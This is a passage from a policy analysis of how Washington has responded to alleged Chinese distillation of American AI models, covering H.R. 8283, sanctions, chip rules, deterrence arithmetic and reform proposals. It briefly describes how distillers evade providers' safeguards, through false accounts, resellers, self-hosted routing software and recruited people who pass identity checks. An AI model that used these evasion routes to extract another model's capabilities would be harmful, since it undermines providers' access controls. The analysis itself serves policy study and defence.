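| Criminal conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt | Not for fraud in opening accounts | Usually a unanimous jury |

The three administrative powers at the top suit providers' evidence, which is strongest on who opened the accounts. They also leave the most room for error, because the accused company sees little of the evidence and the officials who bring the accusation also decide the case. If officials blamed Moonshot for queries that came from a reseller's other customers, Moonshot might have no way to prove the mistake.

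A provider's automatic flag should not satisfy even the lowest of these standards, because most flags can be wrong when distillation is rare. Officials would need evidence that points to a particular company, such as payments from its bank account.

### Warnings from April to July

The White House set out its policy in a memorandum, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. According to Uren, Michael Kratsios promised in it that the government would share information about campaigns, help companies coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web described the memo as a statement of policy that imposed no sanctions.

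In a passage quoted by Asia Times, the memo also acknowledged that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the American policy institute IAPS, recommended that the White House go further by naming specific penalties and addressing distillers' access to advanced chips.

Helping companies coordinate may be difficult, because competitors that exchange information about customers can break antitrust law. Just Security reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but that uncertainty about antitrust law has limited this sharing. The article's author works for an organisation that has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that narrow sharing is legal. The two agencies gave companies a similar assurance about sharing cybersecurity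 information in 2014, and Congress turned it into law the following year.

The State Department told American diplomats to raise distillation with their host governments and sent Beijing a formal protest. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander", as Uren recounts. In June a presidential memorandum directed the defence secretary and the head of the NSA to work with companies to protect models from theft and copying, according to GovExec (2026).

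Washington came closest to punishing one of the accused companies that same month. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), a panel of officials approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The case against DeepSeek concerned help for China's military and intelligence services (Collins, 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*). Although the case was not about distillation, the panel's decision suggests that diplomacy, more than the standard of proof, kept DeepSeek off the list.

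The threats escalated in July. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) appeared on 21 July, and the next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Bessent had the power to impose the sanctions he threatened, and Moonshot was an obvious candidate, but by early December he had not publicly used that power against Moonshot or any other company over distillation.

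### H.R. 8283

Republican Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on 15 April. It would make unauthorised distillation a ground for sanctions, whether or not the model's answers were trade secrets.

The bill calls the offence a "model extraction attack". Someone commits it by extracting a closed model's capabilities without permission in order to build or improve another model. The offence also requires getting round access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms that specifically forbid training on the model's answers.

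Under the bill, officials could infer the purpose from "the totality of circumstances", including the volume and timing of the queries, their concentration on particular skills, the coordinated use of several accounts and any match with another model's development schedule. An engineer testing models for a bank could produce some of the same signs. The bill sets no standard of proof for naming a company.

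The definition would cover any foreign company, not just Chinese ones, that carries out such an attack on an American-owned model. A French start-up that trained a model on answers it got from Claude through a properly registered account could therefore qualify. The definition would exclude xAI, which has reportedly trained on OpenAI's output, because xAI is American. The bill also does not protect open-weight models such as OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b.

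If the bill became law, the government would have to act in stages:

1. Within 180 days, officials would assess which companies had carried out attacks and which resellers had knowingly helped them get round location restrictions. A company that merely offers VPN services for free expression would not count as such a reseller.
2. Within 210 days, the Commerce Department would send Congress a report and publish advice on detecting and preventing attacks. It would update the report each year for three years.
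3. The State Department would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those it found responsible for attacks in the past year. It could not reveal a provider's confidential evidence without permission.
4. Officials would vote on adding attackers, the resellers that helped them and their majority-owned affiliates to the Entity List.
5. The president could freeze the property of any company or reseller identified, but would not have to.

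As written, the compulsory vote in the fourth step seems to cover only attacks that occur after the first assessment is finished. Officials must hold the vote within 210 days of the bill becoming law and may spend 180 of those days on the assessment, which could leave only 30 days of new conduct to vote on. The campaigns that prompted the bill would not require a vote. The president's power to freeze property has no such limit, and officials can already list companies for past campaigns under existing rules.

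Just Security argues that the assessments would put on record evidence that has so far come mainly from the accusing companies, including how much each developer relied on distillation. Officials could do this only if they obtained better evidence than providers have. The bill directs them to consult the providers but gives them no new power to demand a Chinese developer's training records. If a provider refused to release its confidential evidence, the public list might contain little more than names.

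The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April. The Lobby (2026), a website that tracks legislation, records the vote as 43 to 0 and shows no vote by the full House. In June, Huizenga tried to add the bill to the annual defence act. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) gave the Commerce Department the tasks the original gave to the State Department, but it kept the gap in the compulsory vote.

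The defence act may still be the bill's best chance, because Congress has passed one every year for decades. In early December congressional leaders cleared three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment for the act's final version, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. H.R. 8283 is not one of them. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses. The unanimous committee vote suggests that many of them would support a new version, though its sponsors would no longer be in the majority.

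### A bill on voluntary guidance

Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, are behind the AI Cyber Defense Act, a bill introduced on 22 October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on protecting AI models, and would impose no penalties. NIST would also work with industry to define distillation attacks, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

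A bipartisan bill on distillation attacks would give NIST 180 days to start consulting companies. NIST would have to publish its standards within a year of finishing them, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing them. One sponsor argues that distillation encourages stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The bill went to the House science committee.

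A shared definition would make it easier for providers to compare their counts, since Anthropic, the security agencies and H.R. 8283 describe the offence slightly differently. NIST could also recommend a common way to measure detectors' error rates, which no provider has published in detail. NIST's advice might arrive late, though, since NSA, CISA and FBI had already published their own in September.

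### What Washington did in the autumn

On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems. *Sanctions Update* (2026), by the American law firm Steptoe, says the order also covers tools built on DeepSeek's open code and requires government suppliers to keep DeepSeek out of their systems. The department gave the order because it was concerned that DeepSeek might send government employees' data to servers in China. That concern applies whether or not DeepSeek distilled any models.

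In November the chairmen of the House China and Homeland Security committees urged the government to extend the ban to other Chinese models. Yeni Şafak reports that they had investigated for seven months and accused Chinese developers of using false accounts to collect American models' answers. The China committee had already concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably distilled American models illegally. It has since called DeepSeek's R1 the first major public example of a distillation attack, according to PixelMind AI. These reports put political pressure on the administration, but congressional committees have no power to impose sanctions.

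The most important measure of the autumn for Chinese developers was a Commerce Department rule, issued on 16 November and in force three days later, to stop them from getting round export controls by renting restricted chips abroad. It requires licences to ship the most advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies and their subsidiaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies also need permission to continue.

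Officials can apply the rule without showing that a customer distilled anything. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, but The Business Times reports that the company expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. That delay would hurt the company more than most penalties for distillation. However, the rule does not stop Moonshot from buying other models' answers, and fine-tuning a model on them takes few chips.

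A week after the rule was published, the Commerce Department added seven companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. One was Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. This was the closest the department came to listing an accused distiller, but the reason it gave was a "significant risk" that the seven were, or could become, involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*.

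Global Times reported that the notice described no specific violation by Apex. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to use every legal means to fight the listing. The case shows how little the department has to publish when it lists a company. It could list Moonshot for distillation with an equally short notice, and Moonshot would probably give a similar reply.

### Talks with Beijing

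American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. Beijing made no public concession there. The state-run China Daily published *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) on 27 July, and in September China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless.

An agreement would be difficult even if both governments wanted one. China objects to providers' geographical restrictions, and the United States objects to how Chinese companies get round them. China could promise to act against false accounts and resellers without giving up its defence of distillation. It already has its own reasons to do so, since its Ministry of State Security has warned about resellers selling users' data. Checking whether China kept such a promise would again depend largely on American providers' logs.

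China can also retaliate against American sanctions. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the government freeze the assets of people and organisations that help to impose measures it considers discriminatory. Chinese companies can also sue those that carry out such measures. An American cloud company that cut off Alibaba to comply with sanctions could therefore face a lawsuit in China if it did business there.

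### Other governments

Governments elsewhere have mostly dealt with Chinese AI companies over matters other than distillation. Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, and Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices a few days later. Both acted over privacy or security. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Kimi K3's hacking skills, but it didn't have to decide where those skills came from to do so. Agencies from six other countries supported October's advisory on Chinese hacking, but only American agencies signed September's advisory on distillation.

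The European Union has a power that could help establish whether a developer trained on another model's answers, a question American officials mostly avoid. Under its AI Act, developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe must publish a summary of their training data. The summary, which follows an official form, is supposed to cover data produced by other AI models, including through distillation, and name those models if they are on the market. The duty also applies to open-weight models, although developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

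If Moonshot offered K3 in Europe and left Claude off its disclosure form, European officials could ask for documents and test the model. Since August 2026 they have also been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The fine would be for a false or missing disclosure, because the law does not forbid distillation. The EU is not known to have used this power in a distillation case. Moonshot could also withhold its records or stop offering the model in Europe.

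## The case for government action and the case against it

The US government has the power to punish distillers, and the remaining dispute is about whether it should. Most of the authors who want it to act rely on four premises:

1. Each provider sees only part of a campaign.
2. A provider's lawsuit can't reach a developer in China.
3. Intelligence agencies hold evidence that companies lack.
4. Some of the harm falls on the public, so providers have too little reason to prevent it.

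Even if all four are true, they may support milder measures than sanctions.

### Testing the premises

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, explains in the most detail why providers struggle to act alone. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic may see little or none of the exchange, because Amazon promises customers not to share their prompts and answers with the companies that make the models. A distiller can also run free routing software on its own servers, which leaves no outside company with a record connecting it to the queries.

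Moonshot's reported switch to Google's and Meta's models supports this premise. But providers and cloud companies could share what they know without the government punishing anyone. CNAS identifies two legal obstacles, antitrust law and the federal Stored Communications Act, which limits what companies may disclose about their customers' messages and records. The government could issue clearer guidance on both without evidence against Moonshot.

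Just Security argues that private defences are "triage" and can't change a distiller's incentives. That was easier to believe in March 2026 than in November, when people familiar with Z.AI and Moonshot said safeguards had slowed both companies.

The premise about lawsuits is fairly secure for developers in China but less so for resellers, whom Wildeford and Bearman want providers to consider suing.

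It is harder to judge what the intelligence agencies know. CNAS wants the NSA to tell providers who is behind disguised accounts and which networks the resellers use. The NSA collects foreign communications and may well have this information, but the public has seen little of it. CNAS acknowledges that the government lacks the companies' detailed view of their traffic, which is a good reason for the two sides to exchange information but a weaker reason to trust sanctions based on evidence that only officials have seen.

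Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models as evidence of public harm. These contracts show that the military uses DeepSeek, but not that distillation made DeepSeek more useful to it. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj 2026, first published by Lawfare) points out that Anthropic counted far fewer exchanges for DeepSeek than for Moonshot or MiniMax, even though DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest. DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI's models than from Anthropic's. Still, Anthropic's evidence of large-scale distillation is weakest for DeepSeek, the developer whose military customers are best documented.

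Hansen (2026) argues in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* for a different public benefit, which is that a wider American lead would give companies time to slow down and test their models properly. The public would benefit only if companies used the time for testing, and neither sanctions nor H.R. 8283, the House bill on distillation, would require them to.

### When a penalty deters

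IAPS argues that Chinese developers ignored providers' terms because the expected cost was trivial compared with the value of what they could extract. A simple model shows what it would take to change that. Suppose a company gains $G$ from distillation and faces a penalty $S$ with probability $p$. If it cares only about money, the penalty deters it when:

$$pS > G$$

If, for illustration, the gain is 100 million dollars and the penalty is 500 million, the probability of the penalty must exceed 20 per cent for the expected penalty to be larger than the gain.

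Now suppose the government has to prove who sent the queries, that the company trained on the answers, and how much its model gained. It has a 0.9 chance of proving who sent them. If it does, it has a 0.5 chance of proving use in training, and if it proves that too, a 0.4 chance of proving the gain:

$$p = 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.18$$

The expected penalty is 90 million dollars, so distillation is still profitable. If the government only has to prove who sent the queries, the expected penalty rises to 450 million dollars, which is easily enough to deter it.

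The lower standard also punishes more companies that did nothing wrong, or nothing worse than buying Claude through a reseller to help their programmers. Suppose officials investigate 50 companies, of which 10 have distilled and 40 have not. The evidence about who sent the queries wrongly points to distillation for 10 per cent of the 40, or 4 companies. For those 4, the evidence of training is also wrong 20 per cent of the time, and when it is, the evidence of gain is wrong 25 per cent of the time.

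| Expected result | Proof of the sender only | Proof of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Distillers punished | 9 | 1.8 |
| Other companies punished | 4 | 0.2 |
| Share of punished companies that had not distilled | 31% | 10% |

As a compromise, officials could require evidence that ties a company to the accounts, plus a pattern of queries that is hard to explain except as collecting training data. This standard would clear many companies that only wanted help with programming, without requiring access to anyone's training records.

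Mistaken penalties also weaken deterrence. If a company faces a probability $p$ of punishment when it distils and $q$ when it doesn't, distilling adds only $(p-q)S$ to its expected penalty, where $S$ is the size of the penalty. Suppose a Chinese developer thinks Washington is 75 per cent likely to blacklist it anyway, over chips or military links, and that distilling would raise this to 90 per cent. If blacklisting would cost it 500 million dollars, distilling adds 75 million dollars to its expected penalty, which is less than the gain.

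Z.AI's history suggests that the threat of being put on the Entity List may do little to deter distillation. The Commerce Department listed the company, then better known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, as Just Security notes. The US agencies say that Z.AI nevertheless distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. If they are right, being on the list did not stop Z.AI from using American models, and threatening to list it again would have little effect. The case doesn't show how Moonshot, which has more to lose, would respond to a threat tied specifically to distillation.

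The government must also be willing to act. If it can prove who the sender was 90 per cent of the time but acts on only one in five of those cases, the probability of punishment is back to 18 per cent. In June officials approved a listing for DeepSeek on other grounds, then held it back to avoid friction with Beijing. Uren doubts that the Trump administration will risk damaging relations with China over distillation.

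The gain is the least certain number in the model. CNAS infers that distillation must benefit the companies doing it, because otherwise capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error". But at the prices assumed in the MiniMax example, 13 million exchanges cost between a few hundred thousand and two million dollars. A company might spend that much for a modest improvement, or just to find out whether the answers help.

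Safeguards also affect incentives because they can reduce the gain from distillation. If they halved the gain to 50 million dollars, an 18 per cent chance of a 500-million-dollar penalty would be enough to deter distillation. Providers' defences and government penalties therefore reinforce each other, although Just Security presents the defences as unable to change the calculation.

### Objections and replies

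Chinese critics object that Washington is punishing a normal technique. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as widely accepted in the industry. American companies also use it, sometimes training on the outputs of Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

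Just Security replies that the case for action rests on the false accounts and the risk that the Chinese military will benefit, whether or not American companies are innocent. This is a good argument for a sanction aimed at thousands of false accounts, but a weaker one for H.R. 8283, which could also cover a French start-up that used its own name.

#### Research and competition

Rules against distillation could also hurt people uninvolved in these campaigns. Sokhansanj argues that frontier developers learned from everyone else's published work, and that giving them broad rights to stop others learning from their models would concentrate power in a few companies. According to an article in War on the Rocks, models nobody could distil would protect two or three developers and harm all the others. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that some measures could make American companies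 less competitive or divert resources from other important threats.

Supporters reply that a careful definition can avoid most of this. CNAS proposes a definition that would cover only large-scale extraction through unauthorised access that helps a foreign adversary or a company under an adversary's control. That would leave out the French start-up and an American university. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports H.R. 8283 but wants it changed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the providers' industry group, calls the balance particularly challenging.

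Even under a narrow definition, American cloud companies would have to screen customers for links to any developer on the Entity List, a burden that Just Security accepts as a legitimate concern. A cautious company might turn away small foreign customers that are hard to check.

#### Evasion and open weights

Resellers will probably adapt to most restrictions. Uren expects the grey market to survive anything short of a complete ban, because its customers include researchers, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. CNAS reports that one Chinese reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts as an ordinary business expense. Companies on the Entity List have also set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks, according to research cited by Just Security.

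Hansen concedes that companies will evade sanctions but thinks a timely response may matter more than a perfect one. Evasion costs money and takes time, and a developer that gets fewer or worse answers gains less. But each new restriction gives resellers more customers, since people who could once buy openly now need a middleman. A measure that raises the price of a Claude answer by a tenth would have little effect on a company the size of Alibaba.

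Sanctions also can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. Other Chinese developers can run Kimi K3 and train on its answers, so whatever K3 learned from Claude can spread to companies that never opened a false account. Just Security acknowledges an analysis that found that controls on named companies can't easily stop this second-hand spread.

The best reply is that penalties are meant to affect the next model, and that old models lose commercial value as better ones are released. This reply is weaker for security, because if K3 can attack a poorly defended company network today, it will still have that ability next year, though the company may have better defences by then.

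#### Retaliation and allies

American AI companies sell little in China, so Beijing's most serious countermeasure, according to Just Security, would be to restrict exports of critical minerals. China has already used such restrictions, and the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets.

To limit the danger, Just Security proposes increasing the pressure in stages, tying each stage to documented conduct and stating in advance what a company must do to end it. This might help Beijing see sanctions as a response to the use of false accounts rather than an attack on its whole AI industry. But the Commerce Ministry already describes the accusations as an attempt to suppress competition and would probably say the same of even the mildest sanction.

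Broad bans on access could also push allies towards Chinese suppliers. In June the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 cut off foreign customers everywhere. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that, after Anthropic declined to submit a new model to UK AISI before release, British officials feared American companies were going along with Washington's AI protectionism. They also report that four of the five most-used models on OpenRouter in early September were Chinese. OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they are a poor measure of the whole market, but they show that customers have alternatives.

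A ban limited to Chinese-owned companies would avoid most of this damage and make it easier to get allies' help. The Atlantic Council considers that help essential because Chinese developers can work through subsidiaries outside American jurisdiction.

### What each proposal would have to prove

Only sanctions on developers require officials to prove that a particular company ran a distillation campaign. The other measures need much less evidence, partly because they either apply to everyone in a category or punish nobody.

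| Proposal | What someone would have to show | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on developers | That the company was behind the accounts; trade-secret sanctions need more | Just Security, IAPS, Wildeford and Bearman |
| Identity checks for large customers | Who the customer is | Wildeford and Bearman |
| Duties on resellers and cloud companies | That the company failed to check its customers | Atlantic Council |
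| An information-sharing body with antitrust protection | Reasonable suspicion | CNAS, Just Security, Sokhansanj |
| Tighter chip controls | Where the buyer is and who owns it | IAPS, CNAS |
| A bilateral agreement | That each side kept its promises | Just Security favours direct pressure and negotiation |

#### Sanctions on developers

Just Security proposes starting by putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. If they continued distilling American models, the president would bar American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training and impose sanctions on the responsible executives, engineers and resellers. The Treasury would freeze the developers' own assets only as a last step. CNAS proposes freezing resellers' assets first and forbidding American companies to answer the accused developers' queries. The ban on answering queries would stop open sales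 through Singapore subsidiaries, but it would work against a false account only if the provider recognised the customer.

The two camps disagree most sharply about trade secrets. IAPS wants Congress to amend H.R. 8283 so that companies found responsible count as connected to significant trade-secret theft. Officials could then use the 2022 sanctions law without having to show that a model's answers were secret, which is the hardest legal point and one that no court has yet accepted. Sokhansanj warns that such a definition could spread into private lawsuits and give providers control over text they sell to the public.

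#### Checks on customers and middlemen

Wildeford and Bearman propose light identity checks on API customers, especially those with high volumes or business accounts. Focusing on large customers would spare most students and hobbyists, but a distiller could spread its work over thousands of small accounts. Uren reports that some resellers already get past strict checks by sending agents to low-income countries to recruit real people, who verify their identity in person.

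The Atlantic Council would make resellers and business customers disclose their owners, and would have officials track individuals as well as company names. People who ran spyware companies often reappeared at new ones, and reseller operators could do the same. An American rule of this kind would bind Amazon and OpenRouter but have little direct effect on a reseller in China, which already hides from the providers it buys from.

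#### Sharing information

Authors who disagree about sanctions mostly agree that companies should share more information. Sokhansanj, who opposes treating distillation as theft, wants a targeted antitrust exemption for such sharing, and Toner favours sharing threat intelligence because it also helps against other kinds of misuse. The Center for Data Innovation points out that existing law gives the government and the targeted companies no systematic way to exchange this intelligence.

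CNAS proposes a forum in which members turn suspicious prompts into hashes, short codes that companies can compare without showing each other the text. Technology companies already use this method to find copies of terrorist videos. With an ordinary hash, a distiller could avoid a match by changing one word, so the forum would need a type that gives similar codes to similar prompts. Matching codes at OpenAI and Google would suggest that one campaign was targeting both companies, but they could also come from a popular benchmark or from two customers using the same software.

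Lawfare compares information sharing and best practices to the measures that failed to stop Chinese theft of intellectual property over 20 years. The comparison is fair if sharing is all the government does. But companies in those years were often trying to keep intruders out of their networks, whereas a provider that gets a good warning about a distiller can close the account the same day.

#### Chip controls

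IAPS wants the Commerce Department to consider distillation when it decides on chip exports and overseas computing. The government can impose such controls without proving distillation, so they also affect Chinese companies that have never distilled an American model. Kyle Chan told Lin's outlet that he expects the performance gap to widen in the near term, but that the move to Chinese chips could later make China's AI industry less vulnerable to such restrictions.

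#### An agreement with Beijing

There may be a narrow opening for talks. At the July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual-property theft, a US official told Reuters (Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). They made no concrete commitments. Just Security argues that Washington should spell out to Beijing the consequences of further campaigns, and could withhold sanctions if developers gave up their false accounts and made verifiable commitments.

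A US-China agreement about theft would probably fail because even American lawyers disagree about whether distillation is theft. An agreement limited to false accounts would be easier to carry out. An American provider could send Chinese authorities the payment records and addresses behind a group of accounts, and the authorities could identify the reseller or developer that opened them. Chinese police can demand a Hangzhou company's records far more easily than an American court can. The US government would still have to decide whether to believe the Chinese authorities' findings.
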